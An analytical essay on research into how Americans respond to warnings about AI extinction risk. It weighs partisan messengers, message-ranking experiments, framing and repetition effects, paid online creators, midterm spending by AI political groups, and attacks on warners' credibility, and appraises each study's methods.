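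Trump's actual cue points the other way, and its effect is unknown. If he had said nothing about AI, his voters might have been as worried as Harris voters, which would mean he lowered their figure from 72% to 61%. They might just as well have given the same answers anyway, because they dislike regulation or expect more from new technology.

### The pope, the senator and the investor

Pope Leo XIV is the one prominent messenger here who leads neither an American party nor a company. In an NBC News poll of registered voters, cited in a column in The Blaze, people with a positive view of him outnumbered those with a negative view by 34 points, while AI had a net rating of minus 20. But popularity isn't the same as credibility about AI. A Catholic might accept the pope's judgement of what the technology should be for and still prefer a computer scientist's estimate of whether it could escape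 human control.

The closest thing to a test of his influence is a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life. It combined a national sample with samples from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. The institute's report, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, found that voters agreed more strongly with Leo's statement that AI must be designed for the human good, and with Hawley's that AI is a threat, than with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be one of the best things people have ever produced.

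That ranking doesn't show that a pope or a senator is more persuasive than an investor, because each man's statement made a different claim. Someone who thinks AI is wonderful and someone who wants it banned can both agree with Leo that it should be designed for the human good. Andreessen's statement requires readers to accept much more, and 71% of voters in the same survey had a negative view of how AI will affect society. His statement would probably have ranked below Leo's even if all three had been anonymous.

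Pairing each name with each statement would separate the speaker's effect from the statement's. Three speakers and three statements make nine combinations, so a sample of 6,200 would put nearly 700 people in each. About 2,000 people would see each name, enough to measure a speaker's average effect to within about three points. The researchers would have to tell respondents afterwards that some of the attributions were false, or use only statements that all three men would be willing to endorse.

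The Institute also takes a side in the debate. It accuses Republican leaders of trying to "jam" a ban on state AI laws into must-pass bills, and advertises the survey as proof that speeding up AI loses Republicans votes. This doesn't mean it invented the numbers, but its position may have influenced which statements it chose to compare. A milder sentence from Andreessen about curing diseases might have done much better.

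The survey is more informative about its main political claim, that Trump voters in Republican states prefer candidates who would regulate AI companies. Trump had ordered officials to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI, so those voters were disagreeing with their own leader on policy. However, many may not have known his position, in which case it couldn't have influenced them.

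### How a new issue acquires party sides

American politicians were slow to divide over AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), explain why with a survey of 129 state legislators and four case studies of laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can trigger a partisan split:

- how people define the problem
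- which policy tools they propose
- who takes part in the debate
- which established policy area the issue ends up in

In the early years of AI policy, nobody had decided whether AI was a question of civil rights, economic growth or national security, so neither party had claimed the issue. Supporters of a bill could choose the policy area where the politics were most favorable, a tactic that Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. For example, a sponsor might present a rule about algorithms as a technical matter of insurance pricing to keep it out of the bitter arguments over policing and race. Legislators also deferred to academics, whom both parties found credible.

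Those conditions didn't last. Lobbying became more coordinated, AI became linked to issues already associated with one party, and easy agreement on modest measures gave way to disputes over stronger ones. The evidence is mostly historical and qualitative. Only about 2% of the 7,355 legislators whom the researchers emailed took part, and they answered before ChatGPT existed. The laws concerned everyday uses of AI, so applying the four triggers to extinction risk is an inference.

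Public opinion on AI's environmental effects looks like what the fourth trigger would produce. In an Associated Press poll that Common Dreams reported in September 2026, about two thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about these effects. That gap is more than twice the one on whether AI could destroy humanity, presumably because Americans already had party positions on the environment. But about 60% of respondents, regardless of party, favoured limits on new data centers, a more local worry.

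Neither party has yet adopted the risk of human extinction from AI as its own issue. Someone could present it as a threat to national security, which would suit many Republicans, or as a result of corporate greed, which would suit many Democrats. The debate could also become one about bureaucracy, which conservatives in the Engagious focus groups mistrusted.

Jacobson and colleagues also count the people involved among the triggers. They expect academics to keep both parties' support, and civil rights groups and technology executives to provoke opposition. A campaigner who recruits one famous senator gains attention and some trust among that senator's supporters, but also signals to everyone else that the issue belongs to the senator's side. Putting Sanders and Bannon on one stage is a sensible way to avoid this, as long as people hear about both. A Republican who sees only a clip of Sanders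 calling the president ignorant receives an ordinary cue from the other side.

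## Which messages change belief, worry and priority

Anyone who warns about AI also has to choose which risk to warn about, such as extinction, lost jobs, faked videos or chatbots that befriend children. Critics say that extinction warnings fail to influence the public, or that they draw attention away from harm AI is already doing.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint about distraction more carefully in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They took real headlines and opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five items about existential threats from AI, another read five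 about present dangers, and a third read five about benefits, while a control group read nothing.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. The table shows the difference the extinction headlines made compared with reading nothing. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the adjustment, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

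| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
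| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

There is no clear evidence that extinction headlines distract people from present harms. In May, concern about those harms fell by 0.42 points on one measure, narrowly missing statistical significance. In the larger June experiment, the same measure rose slightly, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall as big as May's is unlikely.

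In February, concern about present harms rose along with concern about catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that cites the study, argues that worries about AI generally add to each other. That may be right, but by June the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Ratings are a weak test of distraction, though, because someone can give both dangers eight out of ten and still have only one free evening to write to a representative. Attention is even scarcer inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the result leaves open how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. If a regulator hires five specialists in runaway AI instead of five in biased hiring software, present harms get less attention, whatever the public thinks. Gilardi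 drew a modest conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

The headlines did raise belief in catastrophe, but only by 0.25 on a five-point scale, as if one reader in four had moved up a point and the others had not changed. The effect is clearest for the belief that AI *could* cause a catastrophe, which a person can hold without believing that it *will*. The February question combined the two by asking how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" the problem. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and separated likelihood from impact in the later experiments.

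Even after reading about existential threats, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. Strangely, they rated the impact of both about equally. Perhaps they rated each outcome without comparing it to the other, or gave anything serious a high rating.

### From one sentence to a stack of articles

Shorter warnings seem to do less. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier American experiment, one group read a single sentence saying some people think AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. In that group, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such sentence and 59% of those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems. Adding pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference.

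Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans much more to read, with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing.

Hou and colleagues express the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't, and the answers about testing were about 37 times more probable. A large Bayes factor doesn't mean that views changed a lot. The result was inconclusive for the question closest to AI risk, which was whether humans could lose control of AI.

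Hou and colleagues had no control group and compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers. To avoid repetition, they also asked different questions about testing and control before and after, which may explain part of the apparent loss of faith in testing. The question about society didn't have this problem.

The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI. Half of the versions described a system as thinking and making decisions, and half described the same system as a mechanism. The difference in wording barely affected participants' views, including their fear of losing control. A writer can probably worry less about whether a warning makes AI sound human and more about what it claims.

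Much weaker evidence also circulates among campaigners. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 people to each read one of four short texts, and 79% then said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks. There was no control group, participants reported their own change in concern, and 20 of them were Wilson's friends and family. The differences in results between the four texts could easily have been due to chance, so campaigners can't use the study to choose between them.

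### Jobs and children first, extinction last

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, avoids the common problem of people rating everything highly.

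Each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people picked one as the best 1,200 times and as the worst 500 times (invented figures), its score in the simplest version of the method would be (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or +0.2. A message that people picked as best and worst equally often would score zero.

People found messages about jobs the most persuasive, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often chose inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive themes, and existential risk had the lowest average. Women and people over 65 responded especially strongly to the messages about children, and even people without children ranked that theme second.

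The summary of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the detailed results. Existential risk was the worst or second worst theme for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A ranking like this can't show that extinction warnings fail. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to rank last, even if all six would persuade people to sign a petition. Every group also saw a message, so nobody knows whether the worst extinction message was better than no message.

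Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, in which a user says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been zero. A better message about extinction might likewise have raised that theme's average.

The highest-scoring messages may produce less political action than their scores imply. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Someone who finds the jobs message most compelling may respond by taking an evening course, which does nothing for AI policy.

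### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological causes.

Terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they protect themselves by avoiding the subject or clinging harder to what they already believe. If so, a message that everyone will die would get people's attention but also make them avoid or reject it.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps multiplying. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as big after ten years, but someone who adds the first year's increase each time will expect it to be 11 times as big. Warnings about AI that speeds up its own development depend on this kind of growth, so they may sound absurd to people who expect growth by the same amount each year.

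People remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives (the self-reference effect). Job loss is easier to relate to than an AI takeover, because most people know someone who has lost a job but have seen AI takeovers only in films.

These are well-known findings about people in general, but the message test didn't examine any of them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring, without direct experimental support, that the findings apply to AI. A researcher could test this by adding an explanation of doubling to a warning, or rewriting the warning around the reader's own town, and seeing whether either version did better than the original.

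The existing results count a little against the first cause. Weapons of mass destruction kill enormous numbers of people, yet that theme beat existential risk. Many people in the focus groups responded to the children's theme by bringing up teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues could answer that those deaths are easy to picture and happen to other people, but then the self-reference effect would explain most of the result.

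A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is improbable. Someone who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 2% and the chance of it taking a relative's job at 60% could pick the jobs message without any psychological barrier. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought catastrophe less likely than present harms. To separate this explanation from the others, researchers would have to record each person's estimate first, then compare the messages' effects among people who gave the same number.

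The organisations behind the test had a stake in the result. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to mobilise the public over AI, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They consider extinction a real danger and weren't trying to play it down. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in its June 2025 survey of five countries, so the October result supported a strategy it had begun to form.

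The test is also old for this subject. It took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026 and the news of the Hugging Face attack. Engagious found that news of the attack made future dangers seem plausible to its focus groups. By Trippenbach and colleagues' reasoning, an attack that people can picture should weaken the self-reference problem. Testing the same 18 messages again now would show whether the problem has weakened.

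### Believing it without ranking it

A message can change people's beliefs without changing their priorities. In The Argument's poll, according to Jain, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. More than nine in ten of them, or 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two issues.

In the same figures, only about 2% of voters both expect AI to cause extinction and rank it as a high priority. That is roughly a third, given rounding, of the 6% who rank AI highly. Most voters who care a lot about AI apparently don't expect it to cause extinction, and are presumably thinking about jobs, children or something else closer to their own lives.

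A list of two issues leaves out much that people care about, so the poll's headline goes too far in saying these voters "don't care". Someone may believe that AI will end humanity in 40 years and still put rent and a sick parent first, because those need attention this month or because she sees nothing she could do about AI. A voter who fears losing his job to a machine may well choose "the economy", in which case the survey counts his worry about AI as a worry about the economy.

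Some people who reject warnings about AI may also be disagreeing about priority rather than belief. In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found that the most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems were more important, which 36% of the dissenters mentioned. Many named climate change. Better evidence that AI is dangerous might not persuade these people, since they don't necessarily dispute the danger.

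Jain thinks the danger of AI will seem theoretical to voters until AI affects their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, a colleague who discussed the poll with him, worried that only a crisis would change it. There is a hint of this in the poll, where voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI.

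Search data show a similar pattern. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level around the May 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when the press reported a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that searches are a crude measure of concern, because they jump with the news and may not lead to anything lasting.

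They propose using public concern about the harms people already rank highly. Anger about chatbots and children could lead to compulsory safety tests, outside audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against a catastrophe. They compare this to how separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy merged into "the environment".

Public concern about children using chatbots could also fade once a government sets an age limit. Parents can be satisfied without anyone having looked at whether the next model could escape its developers' control. Trippenbach and colleagues concede this, and say campaigners would have to deliberately link child safety to loss of control.

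### From opinion to signature

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. The largest recent study of behavior is *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), in which AI is the persuader, not the topic. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots spent about seven minutes trying to get people to sign a real petition, while a control group chatted about something neutral such as recycling. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a petition page and submitted it.

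The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also increased donations to the group behind the petition, but only by about 8 pence per person.

The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, a chatbot that supplied facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for a petition, but the worst of eight approaches at getting people to sign it. It still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2, and a chatbot free to combine all the approaches added 23.7.

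Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. They compared only eight approaches, so a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.8 is compatible with their data. The eight approaches also had such similar effects on signing that there was little variation to explain.

In the petition study, opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. If this carries over to AI, the quarter of voters who expect extinction but rank it as a low priority would probably respond more to being given something to do, and a reason to do it today, than to another argument that extinction is likely.

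It is uncertain whether these results apply to AI extinction risk. None of the petitions concerned it, though one opposed facial recognition and another called for an end to the risk of nuclear war. The first experiment's results were fairly consistent across its eight petitions, including the one on nuclear war, so a subject involving mass death doesn't seem to put people off signing. But participants were paid for their time and couldn't easily walk away from the chatbot, and signing a petition takes far less effort than visiting a representative's office.

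To find people already inclined to act, Trippenbach and colleagues sorted roughly 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland into 20 groups by their attitudes and singled out two. The first group is educated city dwellers who use AI enthusiastically and fear for their own jobs. The second is somewhat older, affluent progressives who vote, sign petitions and worry more about the world than about themselves. Messages about extinction may work better with the second group than the average scores suggest, but results of the message test were not reported for either group.

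### How long a message lasts

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions in a single session, as did Hou and colleagues, so neither study shows whether readers were still worried a week later. Research on other subjects suggests that some of the effect would last. The newspaper opinion pieces that Tappin and Hewitt cite kept about half their effect for up to a month.

If the effect of extinction headlines faded at that rate, the June rise of 0.25 would be about 0.12 a month later. An experiment would need roughly four times as many people to detect the smaller effect equally well, plus extra recruits to replace those who skip the second survey. The need for such large samples may explain why so few researchers run follow-up surveys.

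The effects of a long article might fade more slowly than those of a headline, because people who have followed an argument have more to remember. Beliefs might also fade more slowly than worry. A reader can stop feeling frightened within hours and still think, a month later, that AI could get out of control. To find out, researchers would have to ask about belief, worry and priority separately, both on the same day and some weeks later.

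### Comparing the message with the messenger

In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people given good news about AI and the environment ended up about 50 points apart from those given bad news. Whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made a difference of at most about 2 points. These results don't establish that content matters 25 times as much as the messenger.

Testing opposite messages with similar messengers can make the message look more important than the messenger, because the messages differ more. A study that had an AI executive and a trusted scientist each give two slightly different warnings could find that the messenger matters more. In Afrouzi and colleagues' study, where presidents contradicted their own party's usual line on immigration, the speaker accounted for around half of the change in opinion.

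Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment with a fairer range of messengers. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read about either visible or invisible AI risks, with the information credited to scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. The data description includes no results. With only about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two sources only if it was at least about 0.4 standard deviations, which is several times the effect of most single messages on belief.

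Comparing a message effect from one study with a messenger effect from another is even riskier. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, bad news moved opinion by about 15% of the scale. In the geoengineering experiment, a messenger from one's own party moved support by about 4% of the scale compared with a messenger from the other party. The first figure compares a message with no message, while the second compares two messengers, and the studies covered different technologies and asked different questions. The figures therefore don't show that content is nearly four times as powerful as the messenger.

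The choice of scale alone can change the measured effect of a message. In Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment, the extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe by about 6% of the scale's length on a five-point scale, but by only about 3% on a ten-point scale.

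## How rival messages, repetition and choice of channel alter a warning's effect

Outside survey experiments, most people never see a given warning. Those who do may hear a rebuttal the next day, and within a month they forget much of both.

A warning's effect can shrink quickly under these conditions. In a hypothetical case, a warning raises its readers' belief in the danger by 4 percentage points, and one adult in five reads it, so the national average rises by 0.8 points. If half of that fades within a month, 0.4 points remain. If a rebuttal then undoes the remaining effect for half of the readers, the increase falls to 0.2 points, which no ordinary poll could detect. The real effect might be even smaller, because the people who click on an article about AI catastrophe often already know the arguments.

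### When both sides get a hearing

A framing effect is a change in opinion that comes from stressing one consideration over another. Dennis Chong and James Druckman cite an example at the start of their review *Framing Theory* (2007). When a question first mentioned the importance of free speech, 85% of people favoured letting a hate group hold a rally, compared with 45% when it first mentioned the risk of violence.

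Each of those groups heard only one side. Chong and Druckman later tested what happens when people hear both, and *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) summarises the results. If people hear the strongest argument from each side at the same time, the two roughly cancel out. A strong argument beats a weak one even when people hear the weak one repeatedly. But if days or weeks pass between the two arguments, most people go with whichever they heard last, except those who formed a strong opinion at the start. For example, people who first read that limits on urban sprawl preserve open space, and later read that limits make housing more expensive, ended up opposing limits because the first argument had faded by then.

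On this evidence, someone can neutralise a warning about AI by following it with an argument that is about as good.

In those experiments, the researchers chose what people read. Druckman and his co-authors ran a study of 547 students and local residents in the winter after Congress passed its 2010 health care reform. Between the first argument and the opposing one, they let some participants look for information themselves or ignore the subject. Among these participants, the earlier result reversed. The first argument dominated, and people rejected the later one about as firmly as when the researchers repeated the first argument several times. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people mostly look for information that agrees with the opinion they have just formed, which amounts to repeating the argument to themselves.

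Repetition isn't always this powerful. In another framing experiment, with 1,324 participants, hearing the same frame again did not systematically strengthen its effect. Health care was also the subject of a fierce national argument in 2010, so people had reason to read more about it. AI's low salience suggests that most people will read nothing about it between messages, so the latest message should have the most influence. The minority who follow AI closely are probably more like the health care participants, and may still agree with the side they heard from first.

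### The same warning, a hundred times the audience

Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days, far more than similar posts before it. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, although Leike was much more senior than Coxon, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

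Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed more than the argument. Between Sharma's post and Coxon's, most Americans had turned against new data centers, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, had both moved to pause or restrict them. People who were already angry with AI companies were ready to pass on an accusation against them. Other differences may also have mattered, since current colleagues backed Coxon in public and he posted after the attack on Hugging Face.

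A less flattering explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep running into it. A cascade can spread true or false claims, so 100 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right, or that his warning was better founded than Sharma's.

The attention may have raised the issue's importance to voters more than it changed their beliefs. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's salience rose as much in one week as in the previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues after that rise, about level with crime.

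### Paying people the audience already knows

Organisations that warn about AI would rather not depend on a lucky post, and in 2026 several of them paid or trained online creators instead. ControlAI, a British non-profit, had just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A single paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million. An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. On 3 October, a campaign called Team Human, which the Center for AI Safety supported, had creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers ask their followers to sign a call for a global slowdown. (Anyone who subscribes to three of the creators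 counts three times in that total.)

The case for using online creators to warn about AI rests partly on reach and partly on trust. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a month-long camp in Berkeley in July 2026, where nearly 60 creators lived rent-free on condition that they posted a video every day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Nate Soares leads, paid part of the cost. A mentor at the camp, the video essayist CJ the X, thought that the public distrusts AI safety advocates because they seem too close to Silicon Valley. The organisers therefore told creators that they didn't have to post about AI. They hoped that some would build a loyal audience first and bring up AI later because they had come to care about it. One fellow, Avalon Warren, who had 1.3 million followers for her hair and fashion videos, was posting about the Hugging Face attack by the end of the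 month.

Viewers tend to see a familiar creator as trustworthy but not as an expert. Such a creator is a reasonable choice of messenger if people mainly doubt AI executives' honesty, but a weaker one if viewers want to know how likely the danger is. Hank Green, the star of SciShow, said in a statement that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer who trusts Green's judgement might well become less worried after learning this.

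The published results are counts of views and likes, which don't measure belief. A view may last a few seconds, and platforms reward alarming content. A video by Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, did poorly with "blackmail" in its title. It got 10 million views after he changed the word to "murder", based on a detail in the same Anthropic paper. When Transformer's article appeared, the organisers had not yet fully reviewed what the camp had achieved, and one of them hoped to get more views per dollar than ordinary advertising. They could have learned more by surveying a random half of a creator's followers before the video and the other half after it.

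### Who is paying?

The AI industry pays creators too. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises an investigation by WIRED into Build American AI, a non-profit with backers in the technology industry. Its influencers first praised American AI in ordinary lifestyle posts, and later warned about China's progress. Marketing agencies offered some of them thousands of dollars per video and suggested scripts in which they could mention the race with China while cooking or looking after children. Some posts were labelled as ads but didn't make clear who had paid for them.

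Paid posts often carry no label. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced the tracking links in posts on X and concluded that more than 80 influencers had likely been paid, over more than a year, to promote a series of articles about AI. Most of the articles took the industry's side on some issue, some attacked "AI doomers", and only three were cautionary. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong, because the links ran through an address that only one influencer marketing firm appears to use. The problem is wider than AI. In a sting described in NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing payment.

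Payment changes what a listener can infer from a warning. Suppose a viewer thinks a fashion creator would be four times as likely to speak up about AI if the danger were real as if it were not. By the arithmetic used earlier for a scientist, the creator's warning should raise a 10% belief in the danger to 31%. If the creator would have read out any script for the same fee, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 10%. A viewer who doesn't know about the fee will raise their belief 21 points too far.

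That calculation is too harsh on creators who choose causes they believe in, and the Berkeley camp let people post whatever they liked. One organiser said he would encourage a fellow to argue against taking extinction seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and saw none that made that argument. The fellows may all have been sincere, but they were living for free with people who shared one view. Critics accused the camp of manufacturing a grassroots movement, and one fellow conceded that it did "fit the technical definition".

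### $110 million of election spending

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. Its rival wants stricter rules, and Dario Amodei is among its funders. The rival is called Public First and should not be confused with the London polling firm of the same name. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results, with two races still undecided at the time:

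| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | over $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

The win rates provide almost no evidence about persuasion, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked both networks' spending and found them changing tactics amid a bipartisan backlash. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which reports details of that analysis, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

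The closest thing to a direct contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost it in June even though Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Nobody knows how he would have done if neither group had spent anything. He said afterwards that the money had at least raised the profile of AI as an issue. If he is right, advertising can draw more attention to an issue whichever side pays for it, even when it fails to elect its candidate.

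By election day, two thirds of voters thought that AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. The safety advertisements may have persuaded them, but the result is equally consistent with data centers and hacking incidents turning people against AI and the advertisements making no difference. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that other rich donors, Elon Musk and the crypto industry, also lost expensive races, and suggests that heavy spending may have motivated the other side in some of them.

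A group with $60 million could settle part of this cheaply by choosing at random which towns see its advertisements in the first month, then surveying people in those towns and in the others.

### "Doomer", "hype" and "dark money"

An opponent can attack the person who gives a warning instead of answering the warning. Opponents commonly attack people who warn about AI on different grounds.

Calling someone a "doomer" questions their judgement, because it implies they would predict catastrophe whatever the facts were. David Sacks, the investor and former White House adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI. OpenAI's Chris Lehane went further, blaming inflammatory talk by doomers for a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home.

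Calling a warning "hype" questions the honesty of whoever gives it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. In his view, AI companies also want to avoid regulation, but try to do so by overwhelming the public with possible future dangers. thezvi replies that companies pursuing such a strategy would want their staff to talk about extinction, but in practice they discourage it. This is a good objection to the crude version of the charge, but a company could still prefer that only its chief executive speak publicly, because an engineer who talks freely might frighten customers as well as regulators.

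The third kind of attack is about money and hidden coordination, and sometimes alleges a conspiracy. When the Berkeley camp opened for applications, Andreessen called AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". President Trump's description of concern about AI as a hoax is another example.

Any of these attacks can work by raising the listener's estimate of how often the speaker gives false alarms. Suppose the scientist warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. If the word "doomer" leads a listener to replace the 0.2 with 0.4, the warning should raise a 10% belief to 18% instead of 31%. The attack has removed more than half of the warning's effect, even though it makes no claim about AI. This correction is sometimes fair, because some people would warn whatever the evidence and some are selling something.

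But the source of an attack matters too. Sacks has set up his own political group on AI and Andreessen invests in the industry, so a listener should ask how likely each would be to attack the warners even if the warnings were right. The "doomer" and "hype" criticisms are also hard to reconcile, because Sacks accuses the warners of damaging AI companies, while Kayser-Bril thinks talk of extinction serves those companies. A listener who hears both may conclude that everyone in the debate has an ulterior motive, and ignore all of it.

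### What an attack on credibility does

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured the effect of such an attack when the target was a chatbot rather than a person. In December 2025 and January 2026 they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for instance that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed the belief for three rounds with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

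Before the conversation, some participants read nothing. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A third group read this along with true statements about Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans in this group learned that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised their party.

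| Read before the conversation | Average fall in the mistaken belief (scale 0–4) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts and photograph of Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The 28% is the fall from 1.20 to 0.86, and its margin of error runs from 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The claim that the AI favoured the other side therefore made the conversation considerably less persuasive. A general warning that AI systems can be biased had no measurable effect, as the conversation persuaded the fourth group, who read only that warning, about as much as it persuaded people who had read nothing.

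The chatbot still kept nearly three quarters of its effect. That proportion may be slightly too high, because everyone in the comparison had a conversation, and some people who give a firm answer once will give a milder one the next time anyway. If 0.2 points of each fall would have happened without a conversation, the conversations caused falls of 1.00 and 0.66, and the attack reduced the chatbot's effect by 34%.

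People who had read the strongest attack wrote more and argued back more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison take as a sign of motivated reasoning, the defence of one's own side. A careful person might also respond this way after learning that a source is slanted. The effect was not detectably larger among strong partisans or people who especially disliked the other party, which fits ordinary distrust of the source a little better than party loyalty.

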